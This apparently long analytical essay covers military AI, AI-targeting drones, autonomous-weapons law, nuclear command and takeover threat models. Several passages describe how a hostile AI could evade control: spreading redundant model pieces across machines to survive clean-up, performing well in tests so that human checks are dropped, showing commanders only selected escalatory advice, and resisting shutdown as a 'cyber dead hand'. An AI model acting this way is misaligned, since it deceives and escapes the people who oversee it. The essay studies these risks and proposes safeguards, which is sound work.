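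The July strike may not have been the first killing of this kind. A Ukrainian manufacturer says that in a 2024 test near Bakhmut, ten drones flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met, and two Russian soldiers died. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) treats the claim with caution and describes the mission as a one-off. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, calls the July strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians.

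The Zaporizhzhia drone could kill without anyone's approval, but its AI was very limited. Jetson Orin computers in that price range have about 8 to 16 GB of memory. 16 GB could hold at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, about a hundredth as many as the best open-weight model has. Software on such a drone can match a picture to a category, but it can't plan a campaign or recruit other drones by radio.

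Without a radio link, nobody can call a drone back if the target turns out to be wrong, but a rogue AI on a distant server could not take it over in flight either. The AI would have to change the drone's software or instructions before launch, while people still had possession of the drone.

Jamming is the main reason for removing the link. Both armies block radio signals over the front, and a drone that needs no signals can fly on. Such a drone also sends out nothing for defenders to detect, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), although Ukraine has shot at least one down. Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine's own forces are testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently.

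Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on electronic warfare, expects Russia to put AI targeting on its long-range Shahed drones next and calls this only a question of time (Gwara Media, *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, 2026). He thinks Ukraine's own long-range drones will need a similar solution. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also finds Russia moving towards autonomous decisions in steps, mostly at the front. Battlefield conditions create pressure to remove people from these decisions, even if no AI seeks that.

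### The rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Some defensive systems with a human supervisor are exempt from the review.

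The directive therefore does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. A person can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to send a weapon, and with what settings. This is why the phrase "all lawful uses" mattered in the dispute with Anthropic, whose contract was stricter than American law.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill from senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that covers companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would also have to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, and worrying behaviour that they judged material within seven days. If the bill became law, the Pentagon would learn sooner that a model it uses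 had misbehaved elsewhere, as several models did in this year's security tests, but it would still be free to connect the model to any system it chose.

In October 2023, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked governments to agree a treaty by 2026 that would set much stricter rules for autonomous weapons. The Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. It would limit the rest by type of target, area and duration, and require human supervision. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. No such treaty is in force.

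A proposed ban on weapons that target people might not cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, because its software was searching for propane tanks. The drone's lack of any supervision after launch would be easier to object to. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilian objects, whether or not a person steers the drone.

China says it supports a ban but defines the forbidden weapons narrowly, as ones that nobody can stop, that kill indiscriminately and that keep evolving by themselves. Hardly any real weapon meets all three conditions. British policy since 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, and the government says it does not intend to build any that work without it. Like the American wording, the phrase leaves room for argument about what counts as involvement.

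### Nuclear weapons

No government says that it lets AI launch nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that any does. The closest known precedent is Perimeter, a partly automatic system that the Soviet Union built in the 1980s in case its leaders were killed. Once commanders had activated it, it would check for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the leadership. If it found both, the power to launch would pass to a few officers in a bunker, who would reportedly still have to take the last step themselves. Russian officers have said that the system still exists.

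AI is more likely to influence nuclear decisions through the information that leaders see. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of the American nuclear forces, said that AI would help commanders handle data faster but must never make the decision for them. Even under that rule, officers might not recognise a false alarm in time.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle for the United States and China in November 2024. Russia has made no comparable public promise. The 2022 American policy went further than most because it required a human role in actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. In December 2024 Congress wrote into law the related principle that a launch must require positive human action.

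These promises are easier to believe than most, because a leader has little to gain from giving up the decision. But outsiders can't check them, because no inspector can look at the software in another country's command bunker.

### What exists, what governments plan and what people fear

Armed forces use AI daily to read secret intelligence and propose strikes. AI that chooses which object to attack within an area set by a person exists in small numbers and has probably killed people. Agents that search for threats without being asked have been launched in the United States, but little public information about them is available. Britain is still building its targeting web. A Ukrainian expert forecasts that long-range Russian drones will use AI targeting.

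No public evidence shows that a highly capable AI can yet fire many weapons without human approval, the scenario that matters most for premise 2. The most capable models need a person to act on their proposals, and the drones that can act without a person run on cheap computers with little memory. But Maven already sends a choice that a person makes on screen to the unit that will strike. Letting an AI agent make that choice would mainly require new permissions rather than new weapons, though for many strikes a pilot or gun crew would still have to carry out the order.

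## How much damage an AI could do with weapons it controls

If an armed force gave an AI those permissions and the AI then turned the weapons on people, the damage would depend on how destructive the weapons were and how long they kept working once their crews stopped helping. Drones need new supplies almost at once. Attack software needs only computers to run on, and a nuclear missile needs nothing after launch.

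### Drones and vehicles

An autonomous weapon that escapes human control still depends on people for fuel, ammunition and maintenance. This limits how long it can operate and how much harm it can do. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) therefore compares losing control of a single such weapon to an industrial accident.

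A whole fleet could cause a very bad accident. Suppose a hostile AI takes over 10,000 explosive drones that each work once. If 80 percent are ready to fly, half of those hit people and each hit kills two, the toll is

10,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 8,000 deaths

That is more than two and a half times the death toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The inputs are invented and deliberately high, so the result is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. Armies usually store small drones uncharged and separate from their explosives, so soldiers would have to prepare most of the fleet before the AI could launch it. The calculation also assumes 0.8 deaths per drone. Armies in Ukraine use millions of drones a year and kill far fewer people per drone, though a crowd in the open would be easier to hit than soldiers under cover.

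Perfect aim would only double the death toll, while resupply could multiply it many times over. The table still uses 0.8 deaths per drone.

| What the AI controls | Drones used in a year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The first 10,000 drones | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| The same, plus deliveries of 10,000 a month | 130,000 | 104,000 |
| The same, plus factories that make 2 million a year | 2.01 million | 1.6 million |

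Ukrainian officials said their country made roughly two million drones in 2024. But a rogue AI would have to keep the factories running for a year while its drones killed more than 4,000 people a day. Workers would leave, suppliers would stop sending motors and batteries, and a government could cut off the power or bomb the buildings. An AI obeying a government at war would not have this problem, because the government would want the deliveries to continue.

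### Drone swarms and global catastrophe

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, ask whether autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths within a few years, spread over several regions. Killing a million people would take 1.25 million drones at 0.8 deaths per drone. They think swarms are unlikely to reach that scale in the near future because drones are expensive and in limited supply, small ones can't carry much, and getting them to their targets is difficult.

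Maas and colleagues discuss an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that a tiny killer drone might cost as little as $100. If half the drones succeeded and delivery doubled the bill, an attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. An American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms would be somewhat, but not dramatically, less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction. Cost-effectiveness matters much less to an AI that takes over a fleet somebody else has paid for than to a government deciding what to buy.

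The argument about supply is out of date. It relied on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, but Ukraine's reported output for 2024 comes to more than 5,000 drones a day. Maas and colleagues allowed for something like this, noting that people already bought about 5 million consumer drones a year and that a state facing a strong enemy might expand military production quickly.

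Payload and delivery are still serious obstacles. Factories might make insect-sized drones by the million, but each could carry very little explosive or battery power. If each drone carried a bigger bomb, the supply of explosives would become the limit. Maas and colleagues mention delivery only in passing, though it may be the strongest barrier. Most cheap drones can fly only a few tens of kilometres, so trucks, ships or aircraft would have to bring more than a million of them close to crowds on several continents without the crews noticing and objecting.

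A swarm might also work badly in settings its software wasn't trained for. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that targeting software trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. An AI that stole drones built to recognise tanks would probably have to retrain them before they could target people.

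Maas and colleagues allow for some exceptions. Drones could spread a chemical or biological weapon or hit a nuclear power station, though the agent or the radiation would cause most of the deaths. A government could also use drones for mass murder inside its own borders, where it would already control the roads and depots.

### Cyber agents that copy themselves

Dubber and Lazar think the limits on drones do not apply to military AI cyber agents, which are AI systems that a state builds to plan and carry out attacks on computer networks autonomously. Such an agent needs no fuel or ammunition and can copy itself. They accept that an agent on one rack in a data centre would be as fragile as a single drone, but an agent with copies in many countries would survive the loss of any one copy. It might also divide its model into pieces and keep spares of each on different machines, and defenders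 could then never be sure they had removed all of it.

Suppose the agent needs 20 different pieces and defenders clean half of the infected machines, chosen at random. If each piece is on only one machine, the chance that all 20 survive is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If each piece is on ten machines, the chance is

(1 − 0.5¹⁰)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

But if the defenders clean 90 percent of the machines, the agent's chance of surviving falls to about one in 5,000. Spare copies therefore protect the agent very well against a limited clean-up but poorly against a thorough one, unless it occupies many more machines and accepts a greater risk of discovery.

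An agent that survived in pieces spread across many machines would also run slowly. If every token had to pass through 20 distant machines with a delay of 50 milliseconds at each, the agent would produce one token a second and need almost three hours for 10,000 tokens of reasoning. That might be fast enough to plan an attack over several weeks, but not to outmanoeuvre defenders who were hunting it. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that delays and limited bandwidth are real constraints, but regard them as engineering problems that a well-funded state could probably solve within a few years.

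They also overstate how little upkeep such an agent needs. Software companies keep fixing the flaws that attackers rely on, so the agent would have to keep finding new ones. Unlike a drone, it might manage this upkeep without human help.

### Why states might aim them at power and water

Criminals usually want a victim's business to recover so that it can pay them. Governments may instead want to frighten a whole country, so Dubber and Lazar expect military agents to target electricity, fuel and water. If such an agent escaped control, it would already be designed to attack the services that people need to live.

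Dubber and Lazar also describe a "cyber dead hand", named after the Soviet nuclear system. This agent would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed its country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. They think it would appeal most to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons, and that rivalry would push states to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

A dead hand is dangerous even if nobody wants it to go rogue. It has to act without permission and survive attempts to disable it, so its own government might be unable to call it back. It could also mistake a damaged undersea cable for an act of war. It has a drawback as a deterrent too, because a deterrent works only if the enemy believes in it. A state could hardly prove that its dead hand worked without revealing the software flaws it relied on, which the enemy would then fix. Nuclear missiles don't have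 this problem, since an enemy can't disarm a missile just by knowing about it. Dubber and Lazar similarly argue that secrecy about these flaws makes arms control inspections difficult.

In 2025 Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent. They thought AI tools could already handle every stage of an attack except the last, deciding what to do inside a messy real network and doing it, and that reliable independent operation was still only a "technical possibility". Several agents got into networks by themselves during tests in 2026, so the evidence that they can do this is now much stronger, but the evidence on physical damage has hardly changed.

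They reject the objection that such agents would be too fragile, arguing that software can interpret computer networks more easily than a battlefield because data travels in fixed formats. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 were simple programs that could not adapt at all, yet they spread around the world and caused more than $14 billion in damage. This is good evidence that an agent could spread, but weaker evidence that it could do lasting harm, because the worms mostly disabled office computers that their owners could wipe and rebuild.

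An agent that stays hidden could come back after each repair. If a site takes R days to restore and the agent then needs T days to disable it again, the share of time the site is out of service is

R ÷ (R + T)

If restoring the site takes two days and the agent takes another ten to return, the site is down about 17 percent of the time. If the agent can return in two days, the site is down half the time. The owner can break this cycle by disconnecting the equipment and running it by hand, which is why Dubber and Lazar want governments to pay for manual controls and separate networks. Many utilities have put off these measures because of the expense.

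### Why a nuclear weapon needs no resupply

A nuclear weapon does all its damage in one use. Crews have to guard and service a missile for years before launch, but once launched it needs no more fuel, parts or orders. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 140,000 people. At 0.8 deaths per drone, killing that many people would take 175,000 drones. Many modern warheads are far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

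An AI would also only have to cause the first nuclear strike. The country attacked might fire back, and people would then launch the rest of the warheads themselves. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962, which used the entire arsenal, would have killed 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Smoke from burning cities might also cool the climate and ruin harvests. They cite another estimate that even a limited nuclear war could put 2 billion people at risk of starvation, though researchers still dispute the climate models.

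### Six ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely, and only the first gives it any authority over the weapons:

1. **Automated decisions.** A government lets AI order a launch, or choose the targets once a leader has ordered one. Few states seem interested in this.
2. **Time pressure.** AI speeds up a conflict and leaves leaders less time to think. The mere belief that an enemy has faster AI could have the same effect.
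3. **Supporting systems.** AI fails in something that nuclear forces rely on, such as the power grid, an intelligence database or the transport of warheads.
4. **False information.** AI makes it harder for leaders to know what is happening, and a third party could use it to set two nuclear powers against each other.
5. **Attacks on command networks.** Hackers use AI to break into the systems that control nuclear weapons. Some networks serve both nuclear and ordinary forces, so a country may mistake a lesser attack for the start of a nuclear one.
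6. **Fear of losing the weapons.** AI helps one side find the other's submarines or missile launchers. Either side may then see an advantage in firing first.

A hostile AI could use false warnings or slanted advice without any launch authority, because a person would still give the order.

People sometimes catch false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report wrong, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. A hostile AI faking an attack could report a larger, more believable number.

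The usual protection is to check one sensor against another, but this can fail if an AI handles both. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day of a crisis is one in 1,000. A satellite system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 50 percent. If an independent radar of the same quality agrees, the chance rises to 99.9 percent. But if one AI has written both reports, the second adds no information, and the officers may believe they are 99.9 percent sure when they should still be about 50 percent sure.

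Maas and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of the six routes is, so their list is more useful for deciding which systems to protect than for judging how worried to be.

### What crisis simulations have found

The quality of an AI's advice matters for several of these routes, and researchers have begun to test how models behave in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers through 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from about 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could also announce one action and take another.

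In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for battlefields, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

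GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit, so testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look much safer than it was.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) notes that these results produced headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. But the rules of the game encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action on a turn generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Payne also had no human players in the same game to compare with the models. His results are therefore good evidence that these models will use nuclear weapons to win a game, but weak evidence of what they would advise a real government to do.

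The wording of a prompt can change whether a model chooses to launch a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in an imaginary game where launching always won and the victim could not retaliate. The prompt told the models that their leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English but only 17 percent in Japanese. GPT-5.2 launched at least 93 percent of the time in every language and situation. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when its side was losing and never launched otherwise.

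In a version where Sonnet's side was already winning, Touchent also gave the model an English prompt but asked it to reason in Japanese. This cut the launch rate from 93 to 37 percent. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often brought up the moral consequences of a strike. The experiment shows that a model's recommendation can depend heavily on a choice unrelated to the crisis, such as the language it reasons in.

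A much larger study found that models were more cautious. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on thousands of variations of 151 scenarios about real countries, running each variation five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Rates including threats ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Z.ai's GLM. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States.

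The gap between Payne's 95 percent and this 2 percent is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, with two decisions on each. If a model used nuclear weapons on 2 percent of its decisions, independently each time, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48

A rate of nuclear use that seems low for a single answer could therefore lead to nuclear use in almost half of long crises. The scoring rules and deadlines may explain much of the remaining gap.

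Models also answer the same prompt inconsistently. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Elbaum and Panter (2025) are more optimistic. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* found that users could easily reduce escalation. In the study, a small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries through a 14-day crisis, with ten runs for each setting. Making the model's output less random cut its average escalation score by 48 percent. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked it to think about ways to calm the situation cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. The result comes from one weak model, but it fits the evidence that models are sensitive to wording. But anyone who can change the instructions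 could presumably make a model more aggressive just as easily.

None of these studies tested a hostile AI. The models were trying to answer a question or win a game. An AI that wanted a war might behave well in every test and give bad advice only once, in a real crisis. The studies also didn't include a leader who could ignore the advice, and they predate the strongest models of late 2026.

Hostile advice would probably be hard to recognise. If ordinary models recommend a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of cases, one more such recommendation would not look like sabotage. An agent that decided which analyses a commander saw would not have to write the bad advice itself. If an honest model chose a nuclear option 20 percent of the time, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one of five independent runs did so, and the agent could show the commander only that answer.

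### Which outcomes each weapon could cause

| Weapon | Serious but limited harm | Disempowerment | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and vehicles | Yes, with one captured fleet | Only if people keep supplying them | Not at any plausible level of production |
| Cyber agents | Probably, if they can damage equipment | Possibly, through repeated threats | Very unlikely by themselves |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, with one warhead | Possibly, through threats or the collapse of governments | Disputed even for a full-scale war |

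To rule a population, an AI would need force it could use repeatedly. Ten thousand single-use drones could kill thousands of people in an afternoon, but they could not be used to govern a city for a week. Drones could give an AI lasting control only if a state, or a faction that had seized control of a state, kept supplying them. A cyber agent could keep threatening blackouts, but the threat would weaken as people learned to run their equipment without computers. Nuclear weapons can coerce people without being used up. However, an AI could rely on them only while it was actually able to order a launch, and the crews who service the missiles would have many chances to disable them.

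Causing extinction would be much harder. At 0.8 deaths per drone, killing eight billion people would take 10 billion drones, and the survivors would be increasingly scattered and hard to find. A cyber agent that shut down electricity everywhere would also shut down the computers it ran on, and hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity. Even for nuclear war, Maas and colleagues cite analyses in which humanity would probably survive the loss of more than 99.99 percent of its population. Other researchers reply that so few survivors might slowly die out. A nuclear war would also destroy much of what an AI needs to keep running.

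A weapon that kills few people directly could still start a much larger war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous system on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the countries on either side had nuclear weapons, the number of deaths would depend on what the two governments did next and would not be limited by the number of drones.

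## Whether people would keep AI short of resources

Lee's argument depends on people withholding resources from AI. An AI could try to get resources anyway by stealing, hacking or persuading people, but it might not have to. People may willingly give it control of money, machines and weapons because each handover saves them time or money.

### How access passes to AI without theft

Suppose an engineer at an electricity company takes nine hours to plan the next day's power flows, and a colleague takes an hour to check the plan. Checking takes up 10 percent of the total time. If an AI drafts the plan in an hour, checking takes up half. If a better model drafts it in six minutes, checking takes up 91 percent, and the company could plan eleven times faster by skipping the check.

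A rival company then drops its own check and starts responding to price changes within minutes. The first company has to do the same or lose business. If nothing goes wrong for a year, managers at both companies will probably conclude that the checks were a waste of money. By then an AI is directing part of the grid with everyone's permission.

Some checks would survive. A company has a financial reason to keep one if

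e × d × L > c

where e is the chance of a serious mistake in a plan, d the share of mistakes the checker catches, L the loss from a mistake and c the cost of checking. If one plan in 100 contains a $100,000 mistake and the checker catches half of them, checking is worth $500 a plan. If the AI improves to one mistake in 10,000 plans, checking is worth only $5, and the company will probably stop.

A hostile AI could take advantage of this, because managers estimate e from its past behaviour. If it worked carefully for long enough, it could lead them to remove the person who might have stopped it. The company also counts only its own losses, although a blackout might cost its customers far more. Liability law could correct the second problem but not the first.

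Software companies have already given AI extensive access to their code. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's codebase in September. Anthropic gave it that access because it sped up the work.

Kulveit and colleagues call the long-run result of many such handovers "gradual disempowerment". Dubber and Lazar complain that such accounts show only that the outcome is conceivable and give governments little to act on.

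### Why human checks may not survive a war

In war, people can die because a check takes too long. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Beyond Belief* that the United States should develop "empowered military AI", which would make lethal decisions by itself. Much of their case comes from an earlier essay in the same series, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. Its title refers to a television comedy in which two women hide chocolates in their clothes because the production line moves faster than they can wrap.

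Hill and Gerras expect officers to behave in much the same way. More sensors, autonomous machines and connected units will give them more decisions to make, and each will be more urgent. Officers cannot slow the enemy down, so they will improvise as decisions pile up. An officer might approve a hundred recommendations as one package, accept them without looking closely, or change the software's settings without permission so that fewer decisions need approval. Officially a person would still be in charge, but the AI would be making more of the decisions.

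Their best evidence comes from Gaza, where Israel has reportedly used an AI system called Lavender to select bombing targets. One intelligence officer said another 36,000 targets were waiting. Another spent 20 seconds on each target and said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could get through 36,000 targets in 200 hours. A small team using Maven might take roughly 14 minutes per target, or 8,400 hours in total. The Israeli military has denied that it uses AI to identify militants.

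Commanders may also find it hard to notice that a check has failed. Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, point out in *Losing the Loop* that commanders often learn the effects of an operation through the same data systems that informed the decision. An AI that misidentified a building could therefore also report that the strike had succeeded. Annett and Giordano want continuous checks against real conditions, but they expect armed forces to be tempted to skip these checks when pressed for speed.

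### The case for letting military AI decide

Hill and Gerras conclude that keeping a person in every decision is unrealistic. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They also argue that people tire, forget and get emotional, and that human judgment is not guaranteed to stay better than a machine's.

They expect Russia and China to build such systems whatever the United States does. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations, so they will have fewer soldiers. Their rulers have reason to fear a coup, and machines would make them less dependent on troops who might turn on them. Each would also worry that the United States might build such systems first.

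Hill and Gerras want controls. They doubt that arms control will stop these systems, but think it could prevent a costly arms race and the spread of versions with no safety features. They believe the United States will influence such agreements only if it has the weapons too. They would give an AI authority only after it beat human experts in realistic tests.

The account of how checks fail is more convincing than the proposed remedy. An officer with 20 seconds to review each target provides little protection, but an army could allow more time by hiring more officers or striking fewer targets. Speed matters a great deal against incoming missiles, but much less against a building that will still be there the next day. The proposed tests would measure how well an AI fights, and a hostile AI would have good reason to do well on them. A ruler who fears his generals should also be wary of an AI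 that could do their work.

Hill and Blair (2025) raise a related difficulty in *Alien Oracles*. They ask whether a commander would stake thousands of lives on an AI's plan when everything he had learned suggested it was certain to fail. His judgment may lead him to reject the best plans of an AI that is better than he is, but it may also be the only thing that stops a hostile one. He cannot tell from the plan which case he is in.

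Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, takes the opposite view from Hill and Gerras. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called human control over warfare "absolutely essential" to a safe transition to more powerful AI.

Others doubt that AI is ready for this much authority. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds in orderly institutions, and that the uncertainty of war tends to frustrate ambitious automation. In experiments with American staff officers, language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember things over long periods, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Newer models may do better, and such weaknesses would delay a handover only if commanders waited for AI to become reliable.

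The Pentagon's leaders do not seem inclined to wait. In a January 2026 memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "alignment" he may have meant the goals of AI systems or cooperation among officials, but he was clearly putting speed first. He also listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon is measuring success by how fast the military deploys AI, whether or not the AI works.

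In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Some in Congress want more rules, and a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

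### Decades of warning or automated armies

In his Understanding AI essay, Lee predicts that any AI takeover would be a "gradual, multi-decade process", so people could still change course. In his debate with Cotra, he expected companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and keep people for the rest. Even a heavily automated army would then need people to load and repair its weapons, and those people could stop it by refusing to work.

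In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how that remaining share could disappear. She defines three milestones by what would happen to an industry's output if its people, or its AI systems, suddenly vanished. The table uses invented numbers, with output set at 100 when people and AI work together.

| Milestone | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy: AI can just about manage alone | 2 | 60 |
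| Parity: losing AI hurts more than losing people | 40 | 39 |
| Supremacy: people only get in the way | 101 | 5 |

AI has reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner can no longer improve a strong program's play. Cotra expects it to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Those systems would then learn the physical work of making chips, power stations and robots. She thinks that once AI reached supremacy in that work too, it would be better than people at practically any physical contest with a measurable result, including war. Every country's defence would then depend entirely on machines, and AI systems that wanted global power would find seizing it "trivial".

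At that stage, premise 2 would be false for every military AI. But an army would not automatically remove its people once they became a handicap. People still play chess against each other because the rules keep computers out. Armies would need a similar rule to keep people in, and each side would have a strong reason to break it.

Lee's decades might also help less than he expects, because a handover becomes harder to reverse as it goes on. An army that replaces a targeting staff of 2,000 with 20 soldiers and Maven can switch the software off, but it would have to find and train 1,980 people. If its enemies kept using AI, it would be slower than them in the meantime. A slow handover gives people time to notice the danger, but they also have to agree to act before it becomes too hard to reverse.

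### The dispute among AI company leaders

In November 2026, several AI company leaders argued publicly about how much control people should give up to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Supporters of this view give the example of self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI.

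Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern society, which he distinguished from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin,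 2026).

Amodei's distinction makes sense for any single task, but a long series of tasks can add up to something like government. The electricity company in the earlier example only stopped checking one kind of plan, without ever deciding to let AI run the grid. Amodei accepts part of this concern, since he wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build its successors. But he has also argued that if adversaries field fully autonomous weapons, democracies may eventually need their own. His company lost Pentagon business over such weapons, so if even he accepts that reasoning, governments are likely to find it hard to resist.

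### Proposed ways to withhold resources

The table compares safeguards that Lee, Dubber and Lazar, and the blog Nintil propose.

| Safeguard | What it withholds | Main cost | Who has to agree | Under competition or war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air gaps | Access to machines | Staff on site | Each owner, or a regulator | Hold against outsiders, but owners may install AI inside |
| Manual overrides | Lasting control of machines | Working controls and trained people | Manufacturers, owners and armed forces | Weak where speed or jamming matters |
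| Limits on the spread of cyber agents | Attack software and weights | Less secrecy for states, less openness in research | States and developers | Weak, because software is easy to copy and hide |
| Defensive research | Access to networks and computers | Research and constant monitoring | Infrastructure, cloud and telecoms companies | Fairly strong, though attackers improve too |
| Non-digital backups | The ability to cause harm by disabling computers | Spare equipment and regular practice | Each owner, or a regulator | Strong in war, but tempting to cut in peacetime |
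| General resilience | Computing power and dangerous materials | High, and spread over many industries | Many companies and governments | Depends on the measure |

### Air gaps and manual overrides

Lee takes his advice on air gaps from the cybersecurity expert who gave him the list of past attacks. The expert wants workers on site to control every air-gapped system, which would be expensive. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four full-time employees, so a water company with 50 unstaffed pumping stations would need about 210 employees.

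Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, adds that researchers have made isolated computers leak data by radio, but that sending commands into one that nobody has tampered with is much harder. This makes air gaps one of the better defences against an AI outside the isolated system, but they don't protect against one that the owner has installed inside it. The Pentagon, for example, has put commercial models on classified networks that are separate from the internet.

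Lee suggests giving self-driving cars a manual override so that a passenger could take the wheel. This works only if the car has a passenger who notices the problem and still knows how to drive. If nobody can secure the cars, Lee would consider limiting their number, and he thinks people should be similarly careful with advanced robots. Such limits would leave a hostile AI fewer machines to use, but a country that imposed them would give up production that its rivals kept.

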